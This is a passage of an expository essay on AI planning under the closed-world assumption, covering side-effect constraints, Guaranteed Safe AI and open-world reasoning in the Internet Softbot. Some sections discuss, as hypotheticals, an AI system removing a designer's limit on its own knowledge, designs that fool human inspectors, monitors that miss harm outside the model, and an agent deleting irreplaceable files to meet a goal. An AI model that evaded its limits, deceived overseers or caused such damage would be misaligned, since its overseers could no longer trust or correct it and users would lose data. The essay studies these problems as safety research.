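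This history helps explain why the field had money, and perhaps why orderly, fully described worlds appealed to the people who spent it. It doesn't show why anyone chose a particular rule for missing information. To connect the delete list to the sponsors' hopes, we would need evidence that a sponsor asked for the limit or that a designer adopted it to please one. Fikes and Nilsson's account of their frustration with frame axioms explains the delete list without any such influence from sponsors. The connection is weaker still for the closed-world assumption, which Reiter worked on in Vancouver with a grant from the National Research Council of Canada and presented at a workshop in Toulouse.

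The sponsors' interest in control doesn't imply that they wanted confined planners, either. The original proposal for what became Shakey described future automata that could carry out reconnaissance in hostile territory. An army may well want obedient machines to help it control a battlefield, but it would have little use for a scout that could recognize only painted boxes.

The evidence therefore supports the simpler explanation, that these researchers were choosing problems they had some hope of solving. It comes mostly from published papers and technical reports, and a private memo could still show that someone had a further motive. But these systems could do little that anyone would need to restrain. Shakey could travel only on nearly flat floors, SHRDLU's arm existed only on a screen, and their makers struggled to get them to do anything useful at all.

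## What a closed model limits and what it does not

A missing entry has the same effect on a planner whatever the designer's reason for leaving it out. The box robot's planner ignores the trolley, and it would do so just as completely if the designer had wanted to keep the robot away from trolleys. Someone who did want to confine a planner might therefore hope to do it with a small enough world model. The argument would go like this:

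1. The planner can choose only actions for which it has operators.
2. It can use only objects and facts that its world model represents.
3. So it can't plan to reach its goal by means that the model doesn't represent.
4. So its influence stays within the part of the world that the model represents.

If all four steps were right, a designer could make even a very powerful planner safe by keeping its description short.

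### What the trolley shows

The first three steps are true of any planner whose model is fixed. The box robot's planner could search every sequence of pushes and never find a plan that uses the trolley.

Leaving an object out of the model is, in one way, a stronger restriction than a rule against using it. Suppose the designer includes the trolley in the model but forbids the robot to load boxes onto it. The planner might find a plan that technically obeys the rule, such as pushing a box off a ledge so that it lands on the trolley. If the model omits the trolley, the planner cannot find such a loophole, because none of its plans can refer to the trolley.

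How much the restriction rules out depends on the operators. The push operator covers one kind of movement. If a software agent has an operator for running any command on a computer, step 1 is still true of it but excludes very little.

Step 3 also applies only to plans. The robot might accidentally bump the box into the trolley, and the trolley might roll into room B with the box on it. The robot would then have reached its goal in a way that its planner could not represent.

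### Why the vase is not safe

Now suppose the door is open and the description doesn't mention the vase on the box. The push breaks the vase, but the planner records no change because it has no entry for the vase.

Step 4 therefore doesn't follow from step 3. The model determines which actions the planner can choose, but not what those actions do in the room. If the model leaves something out, the planner can't plan to use it as a tool or to protect it. A designer who leaves things out to make the robot safer could easily make it more destructive.

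Lifschitz's conditions for a sound operator don't rule out side effects outside the model, because they cover only facts that the description has terms for. The push operator is unsound when the description includes the vase, but it becomes sound if the designer deletes every mention of the vase, even though the vase still breaks.

Step 4 also requires the premise that the model includes everything the robot's actions can change, and no practical model does. A physical barrier, like the switches that kept Shakey's camera from turning too far, can limit the robot's influence even if the model is incomplete.

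### When the model can grow

Steps 1 to 3 are much weaker if the planner can extend its model. Suppose it watches a colleague wheel a box into room B and adds an operator for loading trolleys. It can still choose only actions for which it has operators, but those now include loading a trolley. The lasting limit is what its learning process can't add to the model.

The same ability might help protect the vase if the planner learns that things fall off boxes. But the planner will prevent the breakage only if its goal or some other rule takes the vase into account. Planning researchers have proposed several such rules.

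### Rules against disturbing things

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked how to stop a planner from doing harm while it follows orders. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent deletes irreplaceable files to do it.

One solution would be to score every possible state of the world. But the planner would then have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine them all. Weld and Etzioni chose two simpler kinds of constraint:

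- **dont-disturb(C)**: if C is true at the start, no action in the plan may make it false.
- **restore(C)**: if C is true at the start, it has to be true again at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false.

Let W₀ be the starting description and W₁ to Wₙ the descriptions after each of the plan's n actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every way of filling in the variables in C, whenever C follows from W₀, it also follows from each of W₁ to Wₙ. The agent doesn't have to repair violations that were there before it started. A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's goal, and the goal overrides a restore constraint.

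For the disk example, the constraint is that every item either is still a file or has been written to tape. Suppose the planner considers deleting paper.tex, which isn't on tape. It compares the effect of the deletion with the constraint and finds a conflict. Weld and Etzioni gave the planner four possible responses:

- **Disavow**: if the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new harm, so the planner can use it.
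- **Confront**: if the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can arrange for that condition to be false.
- **Evade**: the planner can satisfy the constraint another way, in this case by copying the file to tape first.
- **Refuse**: the planner can leave out the action and look for another way to free up space.

The first two don't work here. The file exists at the start, and deleting it always removes it, so the planner must archive the file or leave it alone.

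A dont-disturb constraint can protect only what the model describes. For example, a designer can write dont-disturb(whole(vase)) only if the model has terms for the vase and for being whole. Even then, the planner will approve a push that breaks the vase if the push operator doesn't list the breakage as an effect. Weld and Etzioni explicitly assumed that the agent had complete and correct information, that only the agent changed the world, and that each action's description listed every change it made. They ended by asking how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

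The first PDDL manual, by Ghallab and colleagues, included an optional version of the idea, with the same example about files and tape. But it allowed a plan to violate a safety constraint along the way as long as the constraint was true again by the end. If the constraint is that a fire door stays shut, a robot under dont-disturb can't open it at all, while a robot under the PDDL rule can open it, go through and shut it again. The rules for the 2000 competition left safety constraints out.

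*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies planning with a condition that must be false throughout the plan. The planner learns during its search which states inevitably lead to that condition, so it can abandon them early. Enforcing the rule then takes less computation, but the designer still has to write the condition in the model's terms.

### Counting side effects

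Each of these rules requires someone to think of the thing that needs protection. In 2022, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, looked for a more general method. They define a side effect as any change that results from a plan and that the goal did not explicitly call for, and they give three ways to keep side effects to a minimum:

- change as few facts as possible;
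- leave other agents able to reach as many of their possible goals as possible;
- leave other agents' existing plans working as far as possible.

One example of the difference is a robot truck that drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. A beaver and a raccoon can't cross the oil, so the truck's shortest route cuts them off from the places they may want to reach. The truck can clean at most three squares.

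To find the plan that changes the fewest facts, Klassen and colleagues add steps to the planning problem. After reaching the goal, the planner must check off every fact that isn't part of it, with a one-point penalty for each fact that differs from its starting value. The plan with the lowest total penalty has the fewest side effects.

Without any such rule, the planner's route changed 17 facts and blocked all three of the animals' goals. When it minimized changed facts, it changed 13 but still blocked all three goals. When it minimized blocked goals, it blocked only one, but planning time rose from half a second to 38 seconds. The number of changed facts is a poor measure of harm, at least in this example, because one patch of oil in the wrong place matters more than several elsewhere.

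By the same count, the box robot's push has three side effects: the robot is now in room B, the robot is no longer in room A, and the box is no longer in room A. The broken vase isn't one of them, even if the description includes the vase but the push operator doesn't.

This method improves on a list of prohibitions because it can protect things that the goal leaves out, but only if the model includes them. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a description rich enough "to tell whether a vase is broken".

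A richer description also takes longer to process. In one of Klassen and colleagues' storage problems, tripling the number of objects other than the agents increased the time to set up the count of changed facts from 0.9 to 49.8 seconds, although the extra objects were irrelevant to the task. They attribute the increase to a simple method of listing every possible action and expect a better one would help. Still, a designer who adds vases, rugs and ceiling paint to the model for safety loses some of the speed a short description was supposed to provide.

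An action can cause harm without damaging any physical object. *Epistemic Side Effects*, by Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, extends the problem of side effects to changes in what people know. In an example that Klassen et al. (2023) repeat, a household robot rearranges the kitchen cupboards, and the residents no longer know where things are. A planner could avoid this only if its model included the residents' beliefs as well as the objects in the cupboards.

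### Harm that the model has no word for

To cover this gap, *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) redefines a side effect as any change in the real world that a plan causes and the goal did not explicitly call for, whether or not the model can represent it. By this definition, the push has at least one more side effect, the broken vase.

They expect the problem to change as programs learn their models from data. When one person writes both the model and the goal by hand, the two usually fit together, because the designer has had to think about that part of the world. With a learned model, the person who sets the goal may not know which facts the model includes or what its terms refer to, and may also expect the planner to infer obvious requirements, such as not hurting anyone. But a learned model may have a very large vocabulary and include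 harms its users never thought of, which the planner can then at least try to avoid.

If the vocabulary still has no term for the harm, one option is to have the planner produce several different plans and let a person choose. A person who sees "push the box" and knows about the vase can pick another plan, even though the planner's model cannot express the reason. Klassen and colleagues note that this may take more human effort than is available. It also fails if the person doesn't know about the vase.

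Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, studied a case much like the vase and proposed two remedies. A robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model doesn't include what happens when the box goes over a rug, so the robot takes the short route across the rug and dirties it.

In the first, the robot learns a penalty from feedback, such as a person objecting when the box touches the rug. It then makes a new plan that avoids the penalty as far as possible, within a limit on how much worse it may perform its main task. For example, the user might accept a 10% longer trip to keep the rug clean, but not one ten times as long. This works only if the robot's description distinguishes the places where harm occurs from the others. A robot with no information about where the rug is can't learn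 to go round it.

In the second remedy, called environment shaping, a person makes small changes to the surroundings. The person sees from samples of the robot's planned behaviour that it will cross the rug, and changes the room so that the robot does less damage. The robot's model doesn't need to include rugs. In the box example, somebody would lift the vase off the box before the robot arrived.

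Environment shaping protects things that the model doesn't name, but it depends on a person who knows more than the planner does and on surroundings that people can rearrange. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit both remedies to harms that are undesirable but not catastrophic. That limit is sensible because people may discover such a harm only after the robot has started work, and some first accidents are much worse than a broken vase.

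### Leaving something out on purpose

The early designers left things out for convenience, but a few writers on AI safety have proposed doing so deliberately, to keep a capable system from thinking about something dangerous. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky 2015) names the idea and describes it as a hypothetical limit that stops an AI system from modelling some part of reality, or allows only a deliberately crude model of it. Ideally, the system would also not want to remove the limit. The main example is a system that does not model human minds in detail, partly so that it can't manipulate its programmers.

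Unlike the missing trolley, this would be confinement in the full sense, because it would have to hold even when a better model would help the system reach its goal.

It is hard to keep a system ignorant of one thing because facts are connected. *Epistemic exclusion* gives the example of an AI system meant to predict everything in the world accurately except the contents of your basement. To predict the rest, the system would probably build something that did the same job as a model of the basement, even if it technically wasn't one. Similarly, an AI mathematician that must never know whether 333 is prime might also have to forget how to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), since the product is 333.

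The trolley would cause the same problem in a planner that learns. Suppose the designer blocks every concept of a trolley, but the planner still records where boxes are. A colleague uses the trolley to move boxes from near the lift to room B, so the planner learns that boxes near the lift at noon are usually in room B by one o'clock. It can now plan to leave its box by the lift at noon, which uses the trolley even though the planner has no entry for it. Step 3 then gives the designer very little, because the model still represents the trolley's effect as a pattern in where boxes end up.

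Yudkowsky also sees some reason for optimism, because a partial exclusion might be good enough. People who want such a limit usually have a practical purpose, and they don't need the system to predict everything else perfectly while knowing nothing about the excluded subject. But Yudkowsky wrote at the time that nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion that a system would keep when it examined itself.

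The LessWrong essay *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that a very capable system might remove the exclusion for good reasons. In its scenario, designers have blocked an AI system from thinking about distant superintelligences that might try to influence it. The system notices the block and can't rule out that one of those superintelligences put it there, so it removes the block to check, out of loyalty to its real designers.

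The essay tells a single story about a hypothetical system and admits that there are obvious objections to generalizing from it. The story also assumes that the system can find and edit the block. Even so, it suggests a difference between ignorance and prohibition. The box robot's planner can't notice that it lacks a trolley, but a system that can examine its own reasoning might notice a suspiciously neat gap.

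### Avoiding models of people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a more practical case for leaving people out of a system's model. They urged researchers to put more effort into safe AI systems that do not model human preferences or behaviour.

Kumar and Garrabrant's first reason is that a design's passing inspection is weaker evidence of its quality if the system has modelled the inspectors. Suppose an AI system designs a transport network for a new city, and engineers check the design. A design that looks good to them is probably good if the system has no information about what engineers approve of. But if it has modelled their judgment, it may have found a design that only looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a high score is good evidence of knowledge if the student studied the subject, but weaker evidence if the student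 practised on past papers.

They admit that leaving people out doesn't fully remove the problem, because engineers who keep rejecting bad designs and adjusting the system may eventually end up with one that fools them. But they think this pressure is weaker, because it acts only when the engineers revise the system, not every time the system searches for a design.

Their other main reason is the risk of mistakes in building the system. If a programming error reverses the objective, a system designed to solve puzzles will probably do less damage than one with a detailed model of what people want. An accurate model of people is also most of what a system would need to manipulate them. They also worry, more speculatively, that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

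Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to specify a useful task without referring to what people want. Even an apparently neutral task contains information about the people who set it, and a transport network is built for people. They add that modelling people may be the best way to do many jobs. They suggest that a system trained in a virtual world is less likely to develop a model of people than one trained on human text and video. Large language models, which most people now mean by AI, are trained on human text, so this suggestion does not cover them.

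A transport network affects everyone in the city, even if the system designing it has no model of people. Such a system would find it harder to deceive the engineers, but also harder to foresee that its new line would cut a neighbourhood off from the hospital. Kumar and Garrabrant come close to this point when they discuss measures of side effects. They list these among the methods that don't rely on modelling people, but add that they make most sense for systems acting directly in the world, which will probably need models of people.

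The proposal is therefore most useful for tasks that involve people very little, such as proving theorems. In these tasks, leaving people out of the model removes a means of manipulation and only slightly reduces the planner's ability to foresee the results of its actions.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

A designer could instead try to include everything that bears on safety and then prove that the system does no harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

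- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a **safety specification**, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

If the specification requires the vase to stay whole, but the world model omits what a push does to it, the verifier can produce a valid proof that the push is safe even though the push would break the vase.

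Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add the condition that the world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification. This supplies the premise that step 4 lacked, but only for harms that the specification covers. The model can still leave out irrelevant details, such as the colour of the ceiling.

A closed model can be imprecise. Where the designer doesn't know exactly what will happen, the model can allow for more outcomes than are really possible, which is known as overapproximation. In a cautious model for the box robot, anything could be standing on a box, and a push could break whatever is there. The verifier could not then prove that the push was safe until somebody had shown that the top of the box was empty. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour similarly, by listing a set of things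 that a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case.

They also show how doubts about the model can weaken the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The probability that the system meets the specification in the real world is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this gives about 90% for 100 steps but only about 37% for 1,000. The calculation is simple, but it requires a value for ε, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the chance that they left an object, such as a vase, out of the model.

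One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply because engineers can inspect and correct explicit assumptions.

Their other reply is less convincing. They argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a planner can move boxes reliably even if its model leaves out vases. Its success shows that someone can model what matters for its goal, which may not include what matters to people.

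Critics have objected that the model can differ from the world. Within a year of the proposal, Nora Ammann, one of its authors, collected and answered their objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Andrew Dickson had argued that any proof would apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world, and that a system would also need detailed data about the starting conditions. Tom Dietterich had argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because doing so would require measuring one's own uncertainty perfectly.

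Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the temperature, and it may not need complete data about the starting state. Similarly, a program could guarantee that a virus won't infect people without simulating a human body. It could check whether any of the virus's proteins would help it enter a human cell, and reject the virus if so. This cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies. A virus that destroyed wheat could still pass, because the guarantee covers only human infection.

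Ammann also recommends monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler, more cautious controller if observations differ from the model's predictions. Monitoring is a way to check the model on which the guarantee depends, so it seems unfair to say, as one commenter on Ammann's reply did, that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But a monitor can compare only what it observes with what the model predicts. If the robot's sensors report only the positions of the robot and the box, those positions will match the predictions, and the monitor will not detect that the vase has broken.

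The same commenter dismissed the idea that anyone could produce overapproximations that were both correct and informative. The criticism has some force, because a model that allows for every possible outcome is correct but can't be used to show that any action is safe. Someone asked in another comment how anyone could overapproximate human psychology, given that the proposal is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit it.

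Ammann answers such doubts mostly by narrowing the claim. The approach suits fields that scientists understand well and that don't depend on what particular individuals do, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but is not a promising way to make a chatbot safe. Software is perhaps the best case, because programmers have already proved that a small operating-system core meets its specification, and they can list a program's states far more completely than anyone can list the contents of a room.

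## Planning when some facts are unknown

Programmers may be able to list the states of their own program, but they can't list in advance everything it will find on a shared computer or the internet, where other people create files and airlines add flights. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington therefore gave up the closed-world assumption for the Internet Softbot, a software agent that carried out users' requests by running Unix commands and querying internet services.

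*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) discusses the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). If the softbot had a record of only one Mitchell there and assumed that its records were complete, it would send the memos to that person, who might be the wrong Mitchell. Asking the user every time would be annoying when only one person has the name, as might be true of "Satyanarayanan". The softbot instead runs a command that lists every Mitchell at the university, and asks the user to choose only if there are several. It also records that its information about Mitchells at CMU is now complete.

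If the user leaves out the university, the softbot would have to search the whole internet for Mitchells. It therefore estimates how much work a search would take before starting, and asks the user for more details if it would take a lot.

Etzioni and Weld also discuss safety. They see the greatest danger in the softbot's ability to plan, because different plans for the same goal can have very different side effects. They wanted the softbot to refuse destructive changes, put things back as it found them, use few resources, and block human actions with unintended consequences. These are all rules about behaviour. They never suggest protecting users by giving the softbot a smaller description of the world, and they were working to make that description larger. The rules were still preliminary, and nobody had implemented them. Weld and Etzioni's formal version assumed complete information, which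 the softbot didn't have.

### Recording where knowledge is complete

The softbot's planner was called XII, for "eXecution and Incomplete Information". It kept track of what it didn't know by using two databases, which Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) describe in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*. One contained facts, each marked true or false. The other contained local closed-world information, which recorded the kinds of fact for which the first database was complete. In *Tractable Closed World Reasoning with Updates*, Golden, Weld and Etzioni (1994) call their approach a "middle position" between planners that simply assumed a closed world and logical theories of how to reason about one.

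An entry in the second database has the form LCW(Φ), where Φ is a pattern such as "file f is in /papers". It means that every true fact that fits the pattern is in the fact database. To find out whether a particular fact is true, XII takes up to three steps:

1. If the fact is in the fact database, XII returns the truth value stored there.
2. If it isn't, but the second database implies that XII has complete information about facts of that kind, the answer is "false".
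3. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown".

Suppose the directory /papers contains two files, a.dvi and b.dvi, and both databases are empty. XII runs "ls -a", the Unix command that lists all the files in a directory. It adds the two files' locations to the fact database and LCW(in(f, /papers)) to the other, where f can be any file. Its answers change as follows:

| Question | Before the listing | After the listing |
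|---|---|---|
| Is a.dvi in /papers? | unknown | true |
| Is c.dvi in /papers? | unknown | false |
| Is c.dvi in /tex? | unknown | unknown |

The single LCW entry replaces an endless list of files that are not in /papers. Reiter's rule also avoids such a list, but it applies to the whole database, whereas XII treats missing facts as false only where there is reason to believe its information is complete.

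XII can also lose complete information. Suppose it runs a longer form of the command that also shows the length of each file, so that it has complete information about the lengths of the files in /papers. Later actions affect this in different ways:

- If XII compresses a.dvi, the file's new length is unknown, so XII no longer has complete information about the lengths.
- If XII moves in a new file of unknown length, it loses complete information about the lengths too, but it can recover it by measuring that one file.
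- If XII moves b.dvi to another directory, it loses nothing, because it still has the length of every file that remains.

When a later step depends on the lengths, XII protects them. It might postpone the compression until after that step, or add a step that measures the new file.

These records let XII handle goals that contain the word "every", such as printing every file in /papers. A classical planner replaces such a goal with a list of separate goals, one for each matching file in the planner's description, and domain closure guarantees that the list is complete. XII can't assume this, so it plans a directory listing, runs it, and only then plans to print a.dvi and b.dvi. For some goals it doesn't need the list. One Unix command makes all the files in a directory readable to a group of users, and XII can use it without listing the directory, as long as no later step moves in a file that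 the group can't read.

Running part of a plan before the rest exists is risky because some actions are irreversible. Golden and colleagues illustrate this with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man must open one of two doors. Opening the correct door wins the game, and opening the other kills him. A winning plan therefore exists, but no planner could guarantee to find it, because he can't find out what is behind a door without opening it. A softbot faces a similar problem if it deletes files and learns only afterwards which ones mattered.

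XII concludes that /papers has no third file because it has looked in the directory, whereas nobody had checked the box robot's door. But XII still assumes, among other things, that the operator describes the command correctly. If the designer had used plain "ls", which leaves out hidden files, and described its output as complete, XII would conclude that the listed files were the only ones even if there were hidden files too.

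XII also assumes that its information is correct and that no hidden outside event makes that information out of date. If a colleague saves c.dvi in /papers just after the listing, XII will print only two files but treat the goal as achieved. Golden and colleagues defend this as the usual assumption that the world changes more slowly than the planner plans and acts. They add in a footnote that the softbot relaxed this assumption by giving its beliefs expiry times and recovering from errors.

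### Knowing when to stop looking

An agent that treats missing facts as unknown may never stop searching for them. Suppose a user asks for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. The softbot contacts the airline and finds no such fare. Unless it has recorded that the airline lists all its flights, it must also try travel agents. The same travel agent may appear in several directories under several phone numbers, so the softbot could contact that agent many times.

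XII avoids this by skipping any observation that would serve only goals for which it already has complete information. To measure the savings, Golden and colleagues gave the softbot two sets of problems on a real Unix system, such as finding a file of more than 5,000 words that contains "theorem", or moving files. Each experiment began with empty databases, but the softbot carried information over from one problem to the next.

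| Problems | Local closed-world information | Plans examined | Steps executed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, 13 of them solvable | with | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| 22 problems, 13 of them solvable | without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | with | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

The savings were largest in the set that included unsolvable problems. If no file fits the user's request, a program can stop searching only once it can conclude that no such file exists. With local closed-world information, the softbot did this quickly. Without it, the softbot kept repeating observations and left eight problems in this set unfinished at the limit of 100 seconds per problem. In a typical file search, it listed directories 16 times and looked up the name of the current directory 6 times without getting any new information.

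On the solvable set, the softbot left one problem unfinished when it had no local closed-world information. If its total time counts that problem as 100 seconds, the other 13 took only about 60 seconds, so the information may have saved little or no time on them. It did reduce the number of steps executed from 140 to 55, which matters when a step means contacting a travel agent.

A later journal article, *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, 1997), reports that its reasoning method took an average of about 2 milliseconds to infer that something is false and about 1.2 milliseconds to update the records. The method made over 99% of the desired inferences and cut the number of actions the softbot executed by a factor of one hundred. It draws only conclusions that its records support, but it misses some of them.

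### Exceptions

Exceptions cause some of these missed conclusions. An LCW entry covers every fact that fits its pattern, so a single unknown case makes the entry false, and XII must discard it.

Babaian and Schmolze (2000), in *PSIPLAN*, describe a way to keep the rest of the information. Suppose the planner has the information that a.ps is in /tex and is a PostScript file, that the file "fig" is also in /tex, and that no other file there is in PostScript format. Nobody has checked the format of fig. XII can't record complete information about the PostScript files in /tex, because fig might be one. PSIPLAN can store the statement that /tex contains no PostScript files except a.ps and perhaps fig. In the notation of its later version, this is

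[¬PostScript(x) ∨ ¬In(x, /tex) except {x = a.ps}, {x = fig}]

where ∨ means "or". For every x apart from the two exceptions, either x is not a PostScript file or it is not in /tex.

Exceptions also matter when an action changes the world. Suppose fig is in another directory, and the planner has recorded that a.ps is the only PostScript file in /tex. It follows that fig either is not in /tex or is not a PostScript file. This was true only because fig was somewhere else, so if the planner still relied on it after moving fig into /tex, it would conclude that fig is not a PostScript file without having checked. PSIPLAN therefore adds fig to the exceptions and keeps the information about all other files.

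The follow-up article, Babaian and Schmolze's *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* (2006), applies this to a warehouse robot that may lift only boxes with no fragile items. The planner's information is that no box contains fragile items except perhaps one marked "FragileStuff". When Box10 arrives with unknown contents, the planner adds it to the exceptions. It can still conclude that Box5 is safe to lift, without a list of the fragile items or of everything in Box5.

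A planner that uses an LCW entry could lose useful information in such a warehouse. Suppose it has complete information about the fragile items in box B, and the robot puts in a cup that may or may not be fragile. The planner has to discard the whole entry, including what it implied about everything else in the box. It could restore the entry by checking whether the cup is fragile, if it can.

PSIPLAN does not require domain closure, so it works even if the set of objects is unknown or infinite. The time it takes to update its records grows polynomially with their size, meaning no faster than some fixed power of that size. To keep the reasoning fast, Babaian and Schmolze restrict its general statements to negative information, such as "nothing here is both fragile and in a box". They also leave out actions whose effects depend on conditions, such as a push that moves the vase only if the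 vase is on the box.

*Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, 2000) allows more complicated statements about where information is complete, including some uses of "not" and "or". It uses circumscription to define what follows from them, and restricts the form of the statements so that a program can still answer questions in polynomial time. In its example, a drone photographs a region and assumes that it has seen every moving vehicle there except grey ones, which the camera might miss. When asked whether the drone has seen a particular car, the system answers "yes" for a moving blue car in the region. It answers "unknown" for a moving grey car, a green car that may be parked, and a yellow car outside the region.

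The three methods differ as follows:

| | XII | PSIPLAN | Circumscription method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can record exceptions | no | yes | yes |
| Draws every conclusion its records support | no | yes | yes |
| Allows for objects without names | yes | yes | no |
| Updates its records after an action | yes | yes | not yet in 2000 |

The circumscription method can express the most about a single moment, but it assumes domain closure. That assumption is awkward for a drone, because Doherty and colleagues themselves point out that one continually meets new objects. They also had not yet worked out how to update the records after an action.

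### Belief states and the price of an open world

XII and PSIPLAN avoid listing every possible world state. The more general approach is to plan with belief states. A belief state is the set of world states that are possible given the planner's information. If the box robot's planner is missing only the fact of whether the door is locked, its belief state contains two world states, one for each possibility.

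Each unknown fact that can be true or false independently of the others doubles the number of possible states, so 20 unknown facts allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. There are far more belief states, because any non-empty set of states could be one. Three unknown facts give 8 states and 255 belief states. For 20 facts, the number of belief states has more than 300,000 digits.

How much harder planning becomes depends on what the planner can observe while the robot acts. In classical planning, the planner has complete information about the starting state and every action has a predictable result. A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions that works from every possible starting state, without any observations. A contingent plan can branch according to what the robot observes. For the locked door, these would look like this:

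- **Classical plan:** push the box, on the assumption that the door is not locked.
- **Conformant plan:** turn the key to the unlocked position, which leaves the door unlocked whatever its state was before, and then push.
- **Contingent plan:** try the handle, turn the key if the door is locked, and then push.

Even classical planning is hard in the worst case. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

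Bylander's argument shows why a planner can work with little memory but may need a lot of time. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, the planner tries every possible halfway state. For each one, it checks whether half of the steps are enough to get there and the other half are enough to reach the goal. It splits these shorter problems the same way until only single steps are left. With 20 facts, there are about a million possible states, so a plan never needs more than about a million steps, because a longer one would visit some state twice. The planner reaches single steps after about 20 halvings, so it has to store only about 20 halfway states at once, but it may have to try a million candidates for each.

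The problem remains PSPACE-complete if each operator has at most two preconditions and two effects. It becomes easy if operators have no preconditions, but that is seldom realistic. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) covers operators with one precondition and one effect. Nobody knows whether the problem is then in the easier class of NP-complete problems.

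Haslum and Jonsson (1999), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, proved that conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that it can require an amount of memory that grows exponentially. The planner now moves between belief states, and merely writing one down may take a million entries for 20 facts. The shortest plan may also be much longer, with up to 2^(2ⁿ) steps for n facts. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, showed that the result holds even if every action is predictable and only the starting state is uncertain. He also settled the harder case in which the robot can observe some facts but not others:

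| Information available | Form of the plan | Complexity of deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Known starting state, predictable actions | sequence | PSPACE-complete |
| Unpredictable actions, everything observable | branching | EXP-complete (exponential time) |
| Uncertain state, nothing observable | sequence | EXPSPACE-complete (exponential memory) |
| Uncertain state, some facts observable | branching | 2-EXP-complete (doubly exponential time) |

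Observations help the robot but make the planning problem harder, because the planner has more to decide. A branching plan can respond differently to each thing the robot might observe, so it can have a great many branches, whereas a fixed sequence of actions only has to work in every case.

All these results require the plan to reach its goal with certainty. If the plan only needs to succeed with, say, at least 90% probability and can't use observations, the problem is undecidable, so no program can always give the correct answer. Rintanen explains that longer plans may keep raising the chance of success, so there is no length at which a program can safely stop searching.

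These are worst cases, and many practical problems are much easier. Haslum and Jonsson found that the complexity of conformant planning drops to PSPACE-complete when each fact is known to be true, known to be false, or unknown independently of all the others, and every action preserves this condition. The difficulty comes largely from unknown facts that depend on one another, such as whether a box is in room A and whether it is in room B, together with actions whose results depend on those facts.

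The results help explain why researchers kept the closed-world assumption for so long. Planning is still hard under the assumption, but the planner has to consider only one possible starting state instead of a million.

### Turning knowledge into ordinary facts

A robot can sometimes remove the uncertainty by checking at the right moment. De Giacomo and Levesque show in *Two Approaches to Efficient Open-World Reasoning* that timely sensing can reduce open-world reasoning to closed-world reasoning. If the box robot tries the handle just before it pushes, the planner can treat the state of the lock as a known fact.

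When the robot can't look, a designer can still use a classical planner by changing what the facts are about. Palacios and Geffner (2014), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, translate each conformant problem into a classical one. In their simplest translation, two facts replace the single fact "the door is locked":

- K(locked): the planner knows that the door is locked.
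- K(¬locked): the planner knows that the door is not locked.

If the original description doesn't settle whether the door is locked, both new facts are false at the start. The closed-world assumption is now appropriate, because a missing entry means only that the planner doesn't know something. The push operator requires K(¬locked), so the planner can't use it yet. Turning the key makes K(¬locked) true, so the classical planner finds the conformant plan of turning the key and then pushing. Petrick and Bacchus, in *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*, also represent what a planner knows instead of listing the possible worlds.

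An action can also make the planner lose knowledge. Suppose the planner knows the door is not locked, and then the robot slams it. The door locks if the latch is set, but the planner doesn't know whether it is. The translation therefore includes a rule that removes K(¬locked) unless the planner knows the latch is not set. Without this rule, K(¬locked) would persist under the STRIPS assumption, and the planner might plan a route through a locked door.

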